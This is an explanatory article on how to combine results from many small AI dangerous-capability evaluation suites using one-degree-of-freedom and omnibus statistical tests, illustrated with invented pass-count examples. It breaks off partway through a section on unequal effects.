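# Pooling results from different AI capability evaluations: one-degree-of-freedom tests, omnibus tests and heterogeneity

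## Capability suites, null hypotheses and p-values

AI developers and the outside groups that check their work test new models for skills that could help someone cause serious harm, for example through a biological or cyber attack. They usually rely on many small tests, often with too few questions for any one to settle the matter. Medical researchers and geneticists face a similar problem with small studies, and statisticians have long had methods for combining the results. A *one-degree-of-freedom test* adds up the signed results and checks whether the total differs from zero. An *omnibus test* responds to a departure from zero in any of the results, in either direction. The two can lead to different conclusions from the same data, and how well either works for AI models depends on how the capability tests differ and overlap.

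### Why developers end up with many suites

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, classes a skill as dangerous, rather than just impressive, when it weakens a real obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities try to measure this, usually by giving a model tasks that stand in for some of the steps toward that harm.

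An *item* is a single question or problem. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this term; it is a guide from NAAIMES, a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. A *suite* is a set of items with its own tasks, scoring and elicitation method, and it gives one result per model. The elicitation method is the prompts and tools that testers use to draw out what a model can do. NAAIMES calls a suite an evaluation, and many people call it a benchmark.

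Building a biological weapon takes many steps, and success at one step is weak evidence about the next, so developers use several test suites. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September, covers two long virology tasks that SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped to build. It also covers the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a multiple-choice test with images, and a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past commercial screening. Dyno Therapeutics supplied two more suites, on RNA design and viral shells. Panels of experts also worked with the model and rated its help.

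Outside testers add more results. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Mythos 5.1, it had scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks and also ran a few tests of its own. But suites of hard items tend to be small. For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks, and could not put an upper bound on the model's ability without writing more tasks.

One way to summarise a suite of capability tests is to use its most severe result. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models evaluation this way, ranking tests by severity and taking the highest level of danger that any test detects. It also assumes that a test for a level above the model's true one always comes out negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Real scores are noisier, and a new model can beat an old one on 50 questions by luck. A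 p-value measures how easily luck could produce such a result.

### One suite, from score to p-value

Take an invented case. A developer has eight suites for one hazardous skill, and gives each model 50 items per suite. On every suite an earlier model passes 25 items and the new model passes 30. The results of any one suite form a 2×2 table:

| | Passed | Failed | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 30 | 20 | 50 |
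| Earlier model | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The difference in pass rates is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The *standard error* of this difference is the typical size of its chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the calculation for language models by treating the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of items that someone could have written. A pass rate p on n items then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.069 for the new model and 0.071 for the earlier one. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.069² + 0.071²) = 0.099.

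The *z-score* is the difference divided by its standard error, here 0.10/0.099, or 1.0. A positive z-score means more of the hazardous capability. The standardized effect, δ, is the expected value of z, and it grows with the true difference and the square root of the number of items. A true gap of 10 points gives a δ of about 1 with 50 items per model and about 2 with 200.

The *null hypothesis* is the claim under test, here that the two models are equally able on items of this kind. The *p-value* is the probability, if that claim is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A *one-sided* p-value counts only results in which the new model looks more capable; for z = 1.0 it is 0.16. A *two-sided* p-value counts departures in both directions and is 0.32. When the capability is hazardous, the concern is that the new model is more capable, which is a good reason for a one-sided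 test, but the analyst has to choose the side before seeing the data. Someone who looks at the sign first and then picks the matching side doubles the rate of false alarms. Preregistration, which NAAIMES recommends, prevents this and other problems by having testers write down their plan before testing starts.

The *false-positive rate* is the probability that a test rejects a true null hypothesis. Analysts usually set it at 5%, so a one-sided test rejects when z exceeds 1.645. A z-score of 1.0 is well below this threshold.

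*Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a given effect is present. If the new model really is 10 points better, z will exceed 1.645 only about 26% of the time with 50 items per model. The customary 80% power would require a true gap of roughly 24 points. Miller calculated that detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power in a two-sided test takes about 969 items, under fairly favorable assumptions. The 95% confidence interval for the single suite runs from 9 points worse to 29 points better, so the result is equally weak evidence for and against a difference.

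The z-score also uses a bell-curve approximation, which makes a small difference at this sample size. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible tables directly, gives a one-sided p of about 0.21 for the same data. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against using bootstrap intervals, a popular resampling method, for evaluations that small. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. Reporting no statistics is a more common problem, since only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any, according to a count that Arawjo cites.

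### The choice of reference

The earlier model in this example is the *reference*, meaning what testers compare the new model to. The reference could instead be a human baseline or a fixed threshold, and the choice changes the null hypothesis.

Anthropic's biology results compare Mythos 5.1 with human experts, earlier models and a preset threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the VCT, far above the experts' average of 0.221. It also scored higher than Claude Opus 5, at 0.55, but lower than Claude Mythos 5, at 0.59. On the two long virology tasks, Anthropic had set a threshold of 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Whether 0.58 is a high score therefore depends on the reference. An earlier model's score can also change with the implementation of the test. On the previous implementation of the VCT, the order was reversed, with Opus 5 at 0.59 and Mythos 5 at 0.56, and Anthropic does not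 regard the shift as meaningful.

References differ in how much noise they add. The table below compares the new model's 30 passes out of 50 with three invented references, each at 50%.

| Reference | Null hypothesis | z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, 25 of 50 items | The two models have the same true pass rate | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Expert average of 50%, standard error 5 points | The model's true pass rate equals that of such experts | 1.2 | 0.12 |
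| Fixed threshold of 50% | The model's true pass rate is exactly at the threshold | 1.4 | 0.08 |

The same 30 passes give a smaller p-value when compared with a threshold than with a human baseline, because a threshold has no sampling error. But somebody had to choose the threshold, so this does not make it the better reference. A human baseline depends on which people took the test and how many, so NAAIMES calls for baselines to be statistically robust too.

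It is often most convenient to compare a new model with an earlier one. In November METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on one AI-research task and on information from Anthropic. A null result on such a comparison does not show that the new model is safe if the earlier model was already dangerous, and several small improvements, none of them statistically significant, can add up to a large one.

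### Paired comparison

When both models answer the same items, the analyst can do better than the 2×2 table. Some items are hard for every model and some are easy for every model. An unpaired analysis treats the luck of drawing hard items as if it struck each model separately. A paired analysis takes the difference on each item first and then averages, so that the shared difficulty drops out. In Miller's notation, with s for a model's score on an item,

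Var(difference) = [Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)] / n.

The covariance term is positive whenever the models tend to succeed on the same items. In Miller's example, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, pairing cuts the variance by a third.

The invented suite shows the effect on pass-or-fail items. Suppose both models pass 20 of the 50 items, the new model alone passes 10, the earlier model alone passes 5, and both fail 15. The totals are still 30 and 25. But without any added items, the standard error falls from 0.099 to about 0.077, z rises to 1.3, and the one-sided p drops to about 0.10.

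Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extended the method from two models to any number by giving each question its own difficulty term, shared by all the models. He tried it on six small open models and 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. The test of whether all six models were equal gave p = 0.0005 with the question terms and p = 0.013 without them on the same data. The gain was smaller for comparisons between particular models. Five of the 15 pairs differed at the 5% level with or without pairing, and only three of those five remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

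A paired test needs the result for each item, but developers often publish only totals. The eight-suite example therefore keeps the unpaired figures of z = 1.0 and one-sided p = 0.16 for every suite.

### Eight suites and two null hypotheses

None of the eight results is significant on its own, but all eight are in the same direction. (The z-scores are identical here to keep the arithmetic easy. In practice, chance alone would scatter them with a standard deviation of about 1.) Developers do report patterns like this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model meets or exceeds both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the document. To judge how much evidence such a pattern provides, an analyst needs a null hypothesis about the whole set of suites, and there are two candidates.

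The *global null* is the hypothesis that the new model does not differ from the reference on any suite (δ₁ = δ₂ = … = δ₈ = 0). Testing the suites one at a time is a poor way to check it, because if the global null is true and the suites are independent, eight tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 34% of the time. Mandujano Reyes found the same problem when comparing models instead of suites. He simulated four equally good models and compared every pair, and at least one comparison was significant in 19% of runs.

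Under the global null, if the suites are independent, the eight z-scores behave like draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum of the squares of k such draws follows the *chi-square distribution* with k *degrees of freedom*, which has an average of k. With a single suite, and so one degree of freedom, z = 2 gives a squared value of 4 and p = 0.046, the same as the two-sided p-value for z = 2. Degrees of freedom count the quantities that can vary separately. Six models have only five, because their deviations from the common average must sum to zero. Mandujano Reyes obtained a chi-square value of 22.2 on those five degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.0005. On 15 degrees of freedom, the same value would give a p of about 0.10, because more draws are expected to give a larger total.

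The *mean null* is the hypothesis that the average difference over a population of possible suites is zero, though the difference on individual suites may not be. Suppose the new model is truly 10 points better on four of the suites and 10 points worse on the other four. The global null is then false, and a test with enough items would detect this, but the mean null may well be true. The *heterogeneity*, τ, is the standard deviation of the true differences across suites. It is zero under the global null but can take any value under the mean null.

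*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a similar distinction for the items inside one suite. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must account for which questions happened to be included, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The mean null applies this reasoning to whole suites. A developer who rejects the global null can conclude that the new model differs on at least one of these eight suites. Rejecting the mean null also supports a prediction about a ninth, unwritten suite, provided the eight resemble a random sample of the suites testers might have built, though developers mostly use whatever suites they have.

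## How the main combination methods work

The usual combination methods all test the global null. If it is true and the suites are independent, the p-values behave like draws from a uniform distribution, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An analyst can combine them into one number in almost any way, work out how that number would vary under the global null, and use this to calculate a single p-value. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (Cousins, 2008) lists eight such methods. Cousins takes the length of the list as a sign that the question of how to combine p-values is ill-posed, since the best method depends on information that the p-values do not contain.

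Five methods cover most practical needs. The table applies them to the invented example, where each of k = 8 suites has z = 1.0 and a one-sided p-value of 0.159.

| Method | Statistic | Distribution under the global null | Result for the eight suites | Combined p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | −2Σ ln p_i | Chi-square, 2k degrees of freedom | 29.5 on 16 | 0.021 |
| Stouffer | ΣZ_i/√k | Standard bell curve | 2.83 | 0.0023 (one-sided) |
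| Tippett | Smallest p_i | Chance of a value this small or smaller is 1 − (1 − p)^k | 0.159 | 0.75 |
| Summed chi-square | ΣZ_i² | Chi-square, k degrees of freedom | 8.0 on 8 | 0.43 |
| Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel | (ΣA_i − ΣE_i)²/ΣV_i | Chi-square, 1 degree of freedom | 8.0 on 1 | 0.005 (two-sided) |

The same scores are strong evidence by two of the methods and no evidence at all by two others.

### Fisher and Tippett

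Fisher's method multiplies the p-values together. Ronald Fisher introduced it in 1932 for cases where few or none of the results are significant individually, but the p-values as a group look lower than chance would produce. The product in the example is about 0.0000004. This is not a p-value, because multiplying eight numbers below 1 usually gives a small result. Under the global null, half of all such products fall below about 0.0005.

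Taking logarithms turns the product of p-values into a sum with a known distribution, so we can calculate how unusual the product is. If p is uniform, −2 ln p exceeds x when p is below e^(−x/2), which happens with probability e^(−x/2). This is the upper tail of the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The sum of k independent terms has 2k degrees of freedom, so for eight suites it averages 16 under the global null, compared with 29.5 in the example. Small p-values dominate the sum. A p-value of 0.001 adds 13.8, a p-value of 0.5 adds 1.4, and a p-value of 0.99 adds almost nothing.

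Tippett's method, from 1931, uses only the smallest p-value and corrects for the number of tests. To reject the global null at the 5% level with eight suites, the smallest p-value must be 0.0064 or less, which means a z-score of about 2.5. The smallest p-value in the example is 0.159, and eight suites would produce one at least that low three times out of four if the global null were true. The method ignores the other seven suites' agreement with this result.

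### Stouffer and the summed chi-square

Stouffer's method adds the z-scores with their signs. The sum of k independent draws from a standard bell curve has a standard deviation of √k, so dividing the total by √k turns it back into a z-score. The method is named after the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, whose team used it in a footnote to a 1949 study of American soldiers. They added three z-scores and divided by √3 to test whether men with better attitudes were more likely to be promoted.

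The method gains power when suites agree, because the signal grows with the number of suites, k, while the noise grows only with √k. Eight suites with z = 1.0 each give a combined z of 8/√8 = 2.83, about what a single suite with 400 items per model would give for the same 10-point gap. Positive and negative z-scores of equal size cancel out.

The summed chi-square adds the squares of the z-scores. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* contains an early version, using inoculation data from six estates. Inoculated people had fewer attacks on every estate, but only one estate gave a very small p-value on its own. The six chi-square values ranged from 1.59 to 9.34 and summed to 28.40, which gives p = 0.000081 on six degrees of freedom.

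The invented suites give the same 8.0 whether the analyst squares first or adds first, and a short identity explains why. If Z̄ is the average z-score, then

ΣZ_i² = (ΣZ_i)²/k + Σ(Z_i − Z̄)².

The first term on the right is the square of Stouffer's statistic and has one degree of freedom. The second measures how much the suites' z-scores vary around their average and has k − 1 degrees of freedom. The z-scores in the example are identical, so the second term is zero and all of the 8.0 comes from the first. The summed chi-square test still compares that 8.0 with a chi-square distribution with eight degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 8, while Stouffer's method in effect compares it with one that has one degree of freedom and a mean of 1.

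William Cochran complained in 1954 that biologists were misusing chi-square tests. The ordinary test squares every deviation, so it is not aimed at any particular departure from the null hypothesis and often misses real ones. A significant result also does not show how the data depart from the hypothesis. Cochran advised researchers to decide beforehand which departure is likely and choose a test aimed at it, and to follow up an ordinary chi-square test with others that reveal the pattern. When developers expect a new model to be better on every evaluation, the likely departure is a set of mostly positive differences.

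### Pass-or-fail tables

Cochran's 1954 paper also proposed a test for a series of 2×2 tables. Radhakrishna (1965), in *Combination of results from several 2 x 2 contingency tables*, described the method as taking a weighted average of the differences between two treatments across the tables. Mantel and Haenszel (1959), in *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, developed a closely related test for studies that compare sick and healthy people. For AI evaluations, their test works directly from pass counts, with one table per suite.

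Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of items that the new and earlier models attempt in a suite, M₁ and M₂ the total passes and failures, and T the total number of results. If the models are equally able, the new model should get its proportional share of the passes. Writing A for the passes it actually gets, the expected value and variance of A are

E = N₁M₁/T and V = N₁N₂M₁M₂/[T²(T − 1)].

In each invented suite, the two models together pass 55 items in 100 attempts. The new model passes 30, which is 2.5 more than the expected 27.5. The variance is 6.25. Over eight suites, the excess adds up to 20 and the variance to 50, so the statistic is 20²/50 = 8.0. Mantel and Haenszel's original formula also subtracts one half from the absolute value of the total excess because the counts are whole numbers. This lowers the statistic to 7.6 and raises the two-sided p-value from 0.005 to 0.006.

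The Mantel-Haenszel test adds the differences between observed and expected counts across tables before squaring the total, so opposite results cancel, as they do in Stouffer's method. Mantel and Haenszel designed it for associations that run in the same direction across the tables.

LibreTexts' *Cochran Mantel Haenszel Test* warns against merging all the suites into one table because of *Simpson's paradox*, in which merged data can show the opposite of the true difference. Suppose the new model attempts 20 items from an easy suite and 80 from a hard one, while the earlier model attempts 80 easy items and 20 hard ones. The new model passes 90% of its easy items and 30% of its hard ones, against 80% and 20% for the earlier model. The new model is 10 points better on both suites, but in the merged table it has 42 passes out of 100 and the earlier model has 68. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test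 compares the models within each suite first, which gives a small excess for the new model in both.

This reversal cannot happen if both models attempt the same items. In that case the analyst can use the item-level results, which the developer already has, to treat each item as its own table with two results, one per model. Items that both models pass or both fail then contribute nothing, and the test reduces to *McNemar's test*, which compares the number of items only one model passes with the number only the other passes. In the earlier paired example, the new model alone passed 10 items and the earlier model alone passed 5. If all eight suites had this pattern, the counts would be 80 and 40, and the statistic (without the correction of one half) would be 40²/120 = 13.3 instead of 8.0.

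### Weighting the suites

Stouffer's method counts every suite equally, which makes little sense if one has 50 items and another has 800. The weighted version is

Z = Σw_iZ_i / √(Σw_i²).

The best weights depend on what the analyst expects to find. Suppose that the true difference θ is the same on every suite, and that suite i measures it with standard error s_i. The expected value of Z_i is then θ/s_i, and the expected value of the weighted statistic is

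θ · Σ(w_i/s_i) / √(Σw_i²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most θ · √(Σ1/s_i²). It reaches that maximum when each z-score is weighted in proportion to 1/s_i, one over its standard error, so these weights are best for a common effect.

With these weights, the statistic equals a weighted average of the raw differences divided by the standard error of that average. The raw differences have weights of 1/s_i² because computing each z-score already divides the difference by s_i once. *Computationally efficient meta-analysis of gene-based tests using summary statistics* describes both methods, with an average of genetic effects weighted by 1/s_i² for studies that report effects and a Stouffer test weighted by the square root of sample size for studies that report p-values. Averaging the differences also gives an estimate of the gap. For the eight suites, the estimate is 10 points with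 a standard error of 3.5, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points, compared with −9 to 29 points for one suite alone.

The gain from weighting can be large when suites differ in size. Suppose that seven suites have 50 items per model, the eighth has 800, and the true gap is 5 points on all of them. Each small suite then has an expected z of 0.5, and the large one has 2. Equal weights give an expected combined z of 1.9, and weights of 1/s_i give 2.4. Weighting by the number of items gives only 2.2 because it puts too much weight on the large suite.

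Zaykin (2011), in *Optimally weighted Z-test is a powerful method for combining probabilities*, pointed out that two earlier simulation studies had made this last choice. Zaykin simulated eight studies with between 10 and 1,280 observations each. With each study weighted by the square root of its sample size, the combined test detected a small common effect 80.7% of the time at the 5% level, the same as a single test on all the raw data. These weights approximate 1/s_i well when the studies are equally noisy. When noise differed between studies, power was 78.4% with weights of 1/s_i and 74.3% with square-root weights.

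Zaykin also warns against weighting each study by its observed effect, because using the same data for the weights and the p-values makes the test invalid. If one AI suite reports a pass rate and another reports minutes saved, their standard errors are not comparable and the suites do not share a single θ. Equal weights or square roots of the item counts are then easier to defend.

The 2017 preprint of *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) misprints the null variance of Σw_iZ_i, whose square root is the formula's denominator, as Σw_i instead of Σw_i². The two agree when every weight is 1. Changing every weight in the eight-suite example to 2 should leave z at 2.83, and it does with the correct formula, but the misprinted one gives 4.0.

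### Which method is best

Birnbaum (1954) showed that no single method of combining independent tests is best in general. The only requirement that makes sense for every problem is that the method be *monotone*, meaning that if it rejects the null hypothesis for one set of p-values, it also rejects when some of them are smaller and none are larger. Birnbaum proved that every monotone method is optimal against some alternative, meaning some way in which the p-values could depart from uniform. The analyst therefore has to choose a method based on the departure they expect.

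Heard and Rubin-Delanchy used the Neyman–Pearson lemma to work out which alternative hypotheses each method suits. Under this lemma, the most powerful test of one fully specified hypothesis against another ranks results by their *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable they are under the second hypothesis than under the first.

For Stouffer's method, the matching alternative is a common Gaussian shift. Every z-score still follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, but with mean δ instead of 0. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

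δΣZ_i − kδ²/2,

which depends on the data only through ΣZ_i. The best test therefore adds the z-scores, and it is the same test for every positive δ.

For Fisher's method, the matching alternative is that the p-values follow a Beta(a, 1) distribution with a between 0 and 1. Its density is a·p^(a−1), which rises steeply as p approaches zero. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

k ln a − (1 − a)Σ ln p_i,

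so the best test adds the logarithms of the p-values.

These two alternatives differ mainly in how often they produce extreme results. A Beta distribution with a = 0.5 puts half of all p-values below 0.25, as does a Gaussian shift of 0.67. But the Beta distribution produces p-values below 0.01 about twice as often, and below 0.0001 about nine times as often. Fisher's method suits cases where a few suites produce extreme results.

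If the invented suites' z-scores still sum to 8, but one suite has z = 4 and the other seven have 0.57 each, Stouffer's p-value stays at 0.0023. Fisher's falls from 0.021 to 0.0014, and Tippett's from 0.75 to 0.0003. Darlington and Hayes, two psychologists whom Cousins quotes, give this pattern as a rule of thumb: Stouffer's method tends to yield the smaller combined p-value when the separate p-values are similar, and Fisher's when they vary widely.

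Heard and Rubin-Delanchy are much less keen on Tippett's method. The alternative they found for it has one surprisingly small p-value and requires all the others to be larger, which makes the tests oddly dependent on each other. They conclude that the method is very hard to justify in practice. That conclusion seems too harsh, because it rests on one convenient family of alternatives. Birnbaum found that Tippett's and Fisher's methods both have an optimal property for a common type of testing problem. Marden, in *Combining Independent One-Sided Noncentral t or Normal Mean Tests*, also found Tippett's method *admissible*, meaning that no other method does at least as well against every alternative considered and better against some. For normally distributed data, Marden found the same for Fisher's and Stouffer's methods. Adding up the p-values is monotone but failed this standard because Marden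 considered a narrower set of alternatives than Birnbaum.

Reviews that tried to name a single best method have contradicted one another. In 1978, Rosenthal surveyed methods for psychologists and judged that adding z-scores was serviceable in the widest range of conditions. That same year, Koziol and Perlman found it hard to recommend adding z-scores under any conditions. They were studying chi-square statistics, which have no sign, so their comparison excluded the situation in which adding z-scores does best. For a developer combining results from capability suites, the best method also depends on the alternative hypothesis, and the differences in power can be large.

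### Why two-sided p-values lose the direction

Many evaluators publish two-sided p-values, which are the same for a gain and a loss of equal size. Suppose the results on four of the eight suites were reversed, with the new model scoring 10 points worse instead of 10 points better. The summed chi-square would still be 8.0 (p = 0.43), and Fisher's method applied to two-sided p-values would still give p = 0.30. With one-sided p-values, Fisher's combined p-value would rise from 0.021 to 0.45, and Stouffer's from 0.0023 to 0.5.

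Zaykin therefore considers two-sided p-values generally inappropriate when all the studies test the same hypothesis. They are more suitable when each study has its own hypothesis and the aim is to learn whether any of those hypotheses is false. If a report gives only two-sided values but also says which model did better, the analyst can recover the one-sided value, which is p/2 when the new model did better and 1 − p/2 when it did worse. The analyst can then combine the one-sided values with Stouffer's method and double the smaller tail to get a two-sided p-value. For the eight suites this is 0.0047, in line with the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test.

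Yule noticed that the p-value for the inoculation data ignored the signs of the results, and he tried to account for them. Six results have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs, and all six estates favored inoculation, so *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* divides the p-value of 0.000081 by 64 to get about 0.0000013. This is fair if the analyst had decided in advance to look for six positive results, but it doesn't cover a case with five clearly positive results and one slightly negative one. Stouffer's method handles both cases. Taking the square roots of Yule's six chi-square values as z-scores gives a combined z of 5.1 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.00000015.

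The sign test uses only the direction of each result. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), an evaluation of 14 models, uses one to check whether a newer model rejects more flawed problems than an older one in each of five problem designs. Five designs are too few to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, because even if all five agree, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. In the invented example, all eight suites agree, which gives a p-value of 0.0078, so the directions alone provide much of the evidence.

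### What small suites do to p-values

The formulas for Fisher, Stouffer and Tippett assume that a p-value can take any value between 0 and 1. A suite of 50 pass-or-fail items has a limited number of possible outcomes, so its exact p-value can take only certain values. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that such p-values average more than one half under the null hypothesis. They are too large on average, and the error builds up when an analyst combines them.

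*On the Incorrect Use of Carlisle's Method for Dichotomous Variables* (Tausk, 2022) measures the size of the error in medical data. With 100 patients per group and a 50% chance of "yes" for each patient, two-sided p-values from Fisher's exact test averaged 0.58. With a 5% chance of "yes", which is like a very hard suite, they averaged 0.67. In simulations that combined 20 tables at the 50% rate, Fisher's combined p-value averaged 0.72 and Stouffer's averaged 0.99, but both should have averaged 0.5.

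This makes real differences harder to find, though it does not make false alarms more common. In the invented example, combining the eight exact one-sided p-values of 0.21 with Fisher's method gives 0.071, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. The combined p-value from Stouffer's method rises from 0.0023 to 0.012.

Stouffer's method has a worse problem when an exact p-value is 1. The z-score is then minus infinity, so the combined p-value is 1 whatever the other suites' p-values are. This can realistically happen with AI evaluations. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), testers ran two models a second time on eight sets of 18 to 20 items and compared each set with the first run. All eight exact McNemar tests gave p = 1. In four sets the count was zero both times, but in another Claude Opus 5 changed its verdict on seven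 of 18 items, though its total moved only from 9 to 8. Adding a ninth comparison with a p-value of one in a billion would still leave the combined p-value at 1.

A common remedy is the *mid-p-value*, which adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of anything more extreme. For one invented suite the mid-p-value is 0.162, and combining eight such values gives 0.023 with Fisher's method and 0.0027 with Stouffer's, close to the original figures. When two runs do not differ on any item, the one-sided mid-p-value is 0.5 and the z-score is 0, so an uninformative suite no longer ruins the total.

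Mid-p-values can be slightly too small, however, so the usual chi-square table for Fisher's method does not guarantee the stated false-positive rate. In *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015), Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson derived bounds that restore the guarantee, and found that the corrected method was often considerably more powerful than using ordinary p-values from discrete tests. Common software does not make these adjustments. According to its documentation, *combine_pvalues* in the popular Python library SciPy is intended only for continuous tests and will give systematically wrong results for discrete ones.

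When the pass counts are available, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test avoids most of this trouble because it doesn't compute a p-value for each suite. A suite that both models fail completely adds zero to both the excess and the variance, so it doesn't affect the result. Mantel and Haenszel noted that the individual tables can be very small, since only their sum has to follow a bell curve. That still requires a reasonable number of items on which the models could differ, and few suites contribute any if nearly all are at 0% or 100%.

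## When the one-degree-of-freedom test has more power

On the eight invented suites, Stouffer's method gives a p-value of 0.0023 and the summed chi-square gives 0.43. We can't tell from one set of scores which test is better, because another draw of items would have given different scores. Power is the probability, over all possible draws, that a test detects a real difference. To calculate it, suppose the k suites are independent and each z-score follows a bell curve with mean δ_i and standard deviation 1. If the new model is truly 10 points better on all eight suites, each δ_i is about 1. At the 5% level, the one-sided Stouffer test then detects the difference 88% of the time, the summed chi-square (the omnibus test here) detects it 48% of the time, and a one-sided test on a single suite detects it 26% of the time.

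### The two parts of the omnibus statistic

The gap comes from the identity that links the two statistics, which takes only a few lines to derive. Write each z-score as the average plus a deviation from it, Z_i = Z̄ + (Z_i − Z̄), and square both sides:

Z_i² = Z̄² + 2Z̄(Z_i − Z̄) + (Z_i − Z̄)².

Now add up the k suites. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so the middle terms cancel and leave

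ΣZ_i² = kZ̄² + Σ(Z_i − Z̄)².

kZ̄² is the square of Stouffer's statistic, and the remaining sum measures how much the suites disagree. That sum has k − 1 degrees of freedom because any k − 1 of the deviations determine the last. The average and the deviations are uncorrelated, so for normally distributed data they are independent.

The expected values of the two parts show where a real difference between the models turns up. With δ̄ for the average of the δ_i,

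- kZ̄² has an expected value of 1 + kδ̄²
- Σ(Z_i − Z̄)² has an expected value of (k − 1) + Σ(δ_i − δ̄)².

If the new model's advantage is the same on every suite, Σ(δ_i − δ̄)² is zero. With eight suites, the disagreement part then averages 7, with a standard deviation of 3.7, whether or not the new model is better, so it adds only noise to the omnibus statistic. If every δ_i is 1 rather than 0, the average of kZ̄² rises from 1 to 9, far above its two-sided 5% threshold of 3.84. The average of the omnibus statistic also rises by 8, from 8 to 16, but its threshold is 15.5, so the omnibus test misses the difference about half the time.

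Geneticists often face this problem when they test whether a group of variants in a gene, each too rare to test alone, affects a trait. They can add up the variants' scores, which is called a burden test, or add up the squared scores. *X-chromosome Multilocus Association Studies for Common and Rare Variants* (2025) states the burden test's assumption that each variant's effect is a chosen weight times a single unknown number. Because only that number can vary, the test has one degree of freedom. In *Pooled Association Tests for Rare Genetic Variants*, Derkach, Lawless and Sun (2012) derived the split above for any set of weights. They found that the burden test is optimal when the disagreement part contains no signal, and that its advantage disappears as that signal grows.

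### How many items each test needs

The *noncentrality* of a chi-square statistic is the amount that a real effect adds to its expected value. It is Σδ_i² for the omnibus test and (Σδ_i)²/k, or kδ̄², for the square of the equal-weight Stouffer statistic. For a given significance level and degrees of freedom, power depends only on the noncentrality.

For the one-sided Stouffer test to have 80% power at the 5% level, the expected z-score must exceed the threshold of 1.645 by 0.84, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The noncentrality must therefore be (1.645 + 0.84)², or 6.18. At the same level and power, an omnibus test on eight degrees of freedom requires a noncentrality of 15.02, calculated from the noncentral chi-square distribution.

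When all eight effects equal δ, both tests have noncentrality 8δ². The Stouffer test needs δ = √(6.18/8) = 0.88 per suite, and the omnibus test needs δ = √(15.02/8) = 1.37. Because δ² is proportional to the number of items, the omnibus test needs about 2.4 times as many items (15.02/6.18). To detect a 10-point gap in the invented example, the Stouffer test needs about 38 items per suite for each model, and the omnibus test needs about 92. Over eight suites, the difference is more than 400 items for each model.

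Part of this saving comes from testing in only one direction, not from combining suites. The omnibus test counts departures in both directions, and even with a single suite, a two-sided test needs a noncentrality of 7.85, compared with 6.18 for a one-sided test. Testing in both directions therefore requires 27% more items, and the seven extra degrees of freedom multiply the requirement by a further 1.9.

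The one-degree-of-freedom test's advantage grows with the number of suites. The table gives the δ per suite at which each test has 80% power at the 5% level, when the effect is the same on every suite.

| Suites | One-sided Stouffer | Omnibus | Ratio of items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.80 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.19 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.37 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 3.1 |
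| 32 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 4.1 |

The required δ for the Stouffer test is 2.49/√k, so it falls as k^(−1/2), and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many suites. For the omnibus test, the signal is kδ² and the noise under the global null has a standard deviation of √(2k), so the signal-to-noise ratio is δ²√(k/2). Keeping this ratio constant makes the required δ fall only as k^(−1/4). With many suites, halving the detectable effect takes about sixteen times as many. (At the small numbers in the table, the required δ falls somewhat faster, because the normal approximation to the chi-square is still rough.) A developer who splits a fixed budget of items among more suites loses no power with Stouffer's method if the effect is common to all of them, but loses power with the omnibus test.

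### When the effects are unequal

A new model is unlikely to improve by exactly the same amount on every suite. Liu, Liu and Lin (2023), in *Ensemble methods for testing a global null*, work out how much efficiency a sum with fixed weights loses when the weights do not match the true effects. If the weights and the effects are treated as vectors in k-dimensional space, the sum's efficiency relative to a sum with perfect weights is the squared cosine of the angle between them.

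For independent suites and equal weights, the squared cosine is

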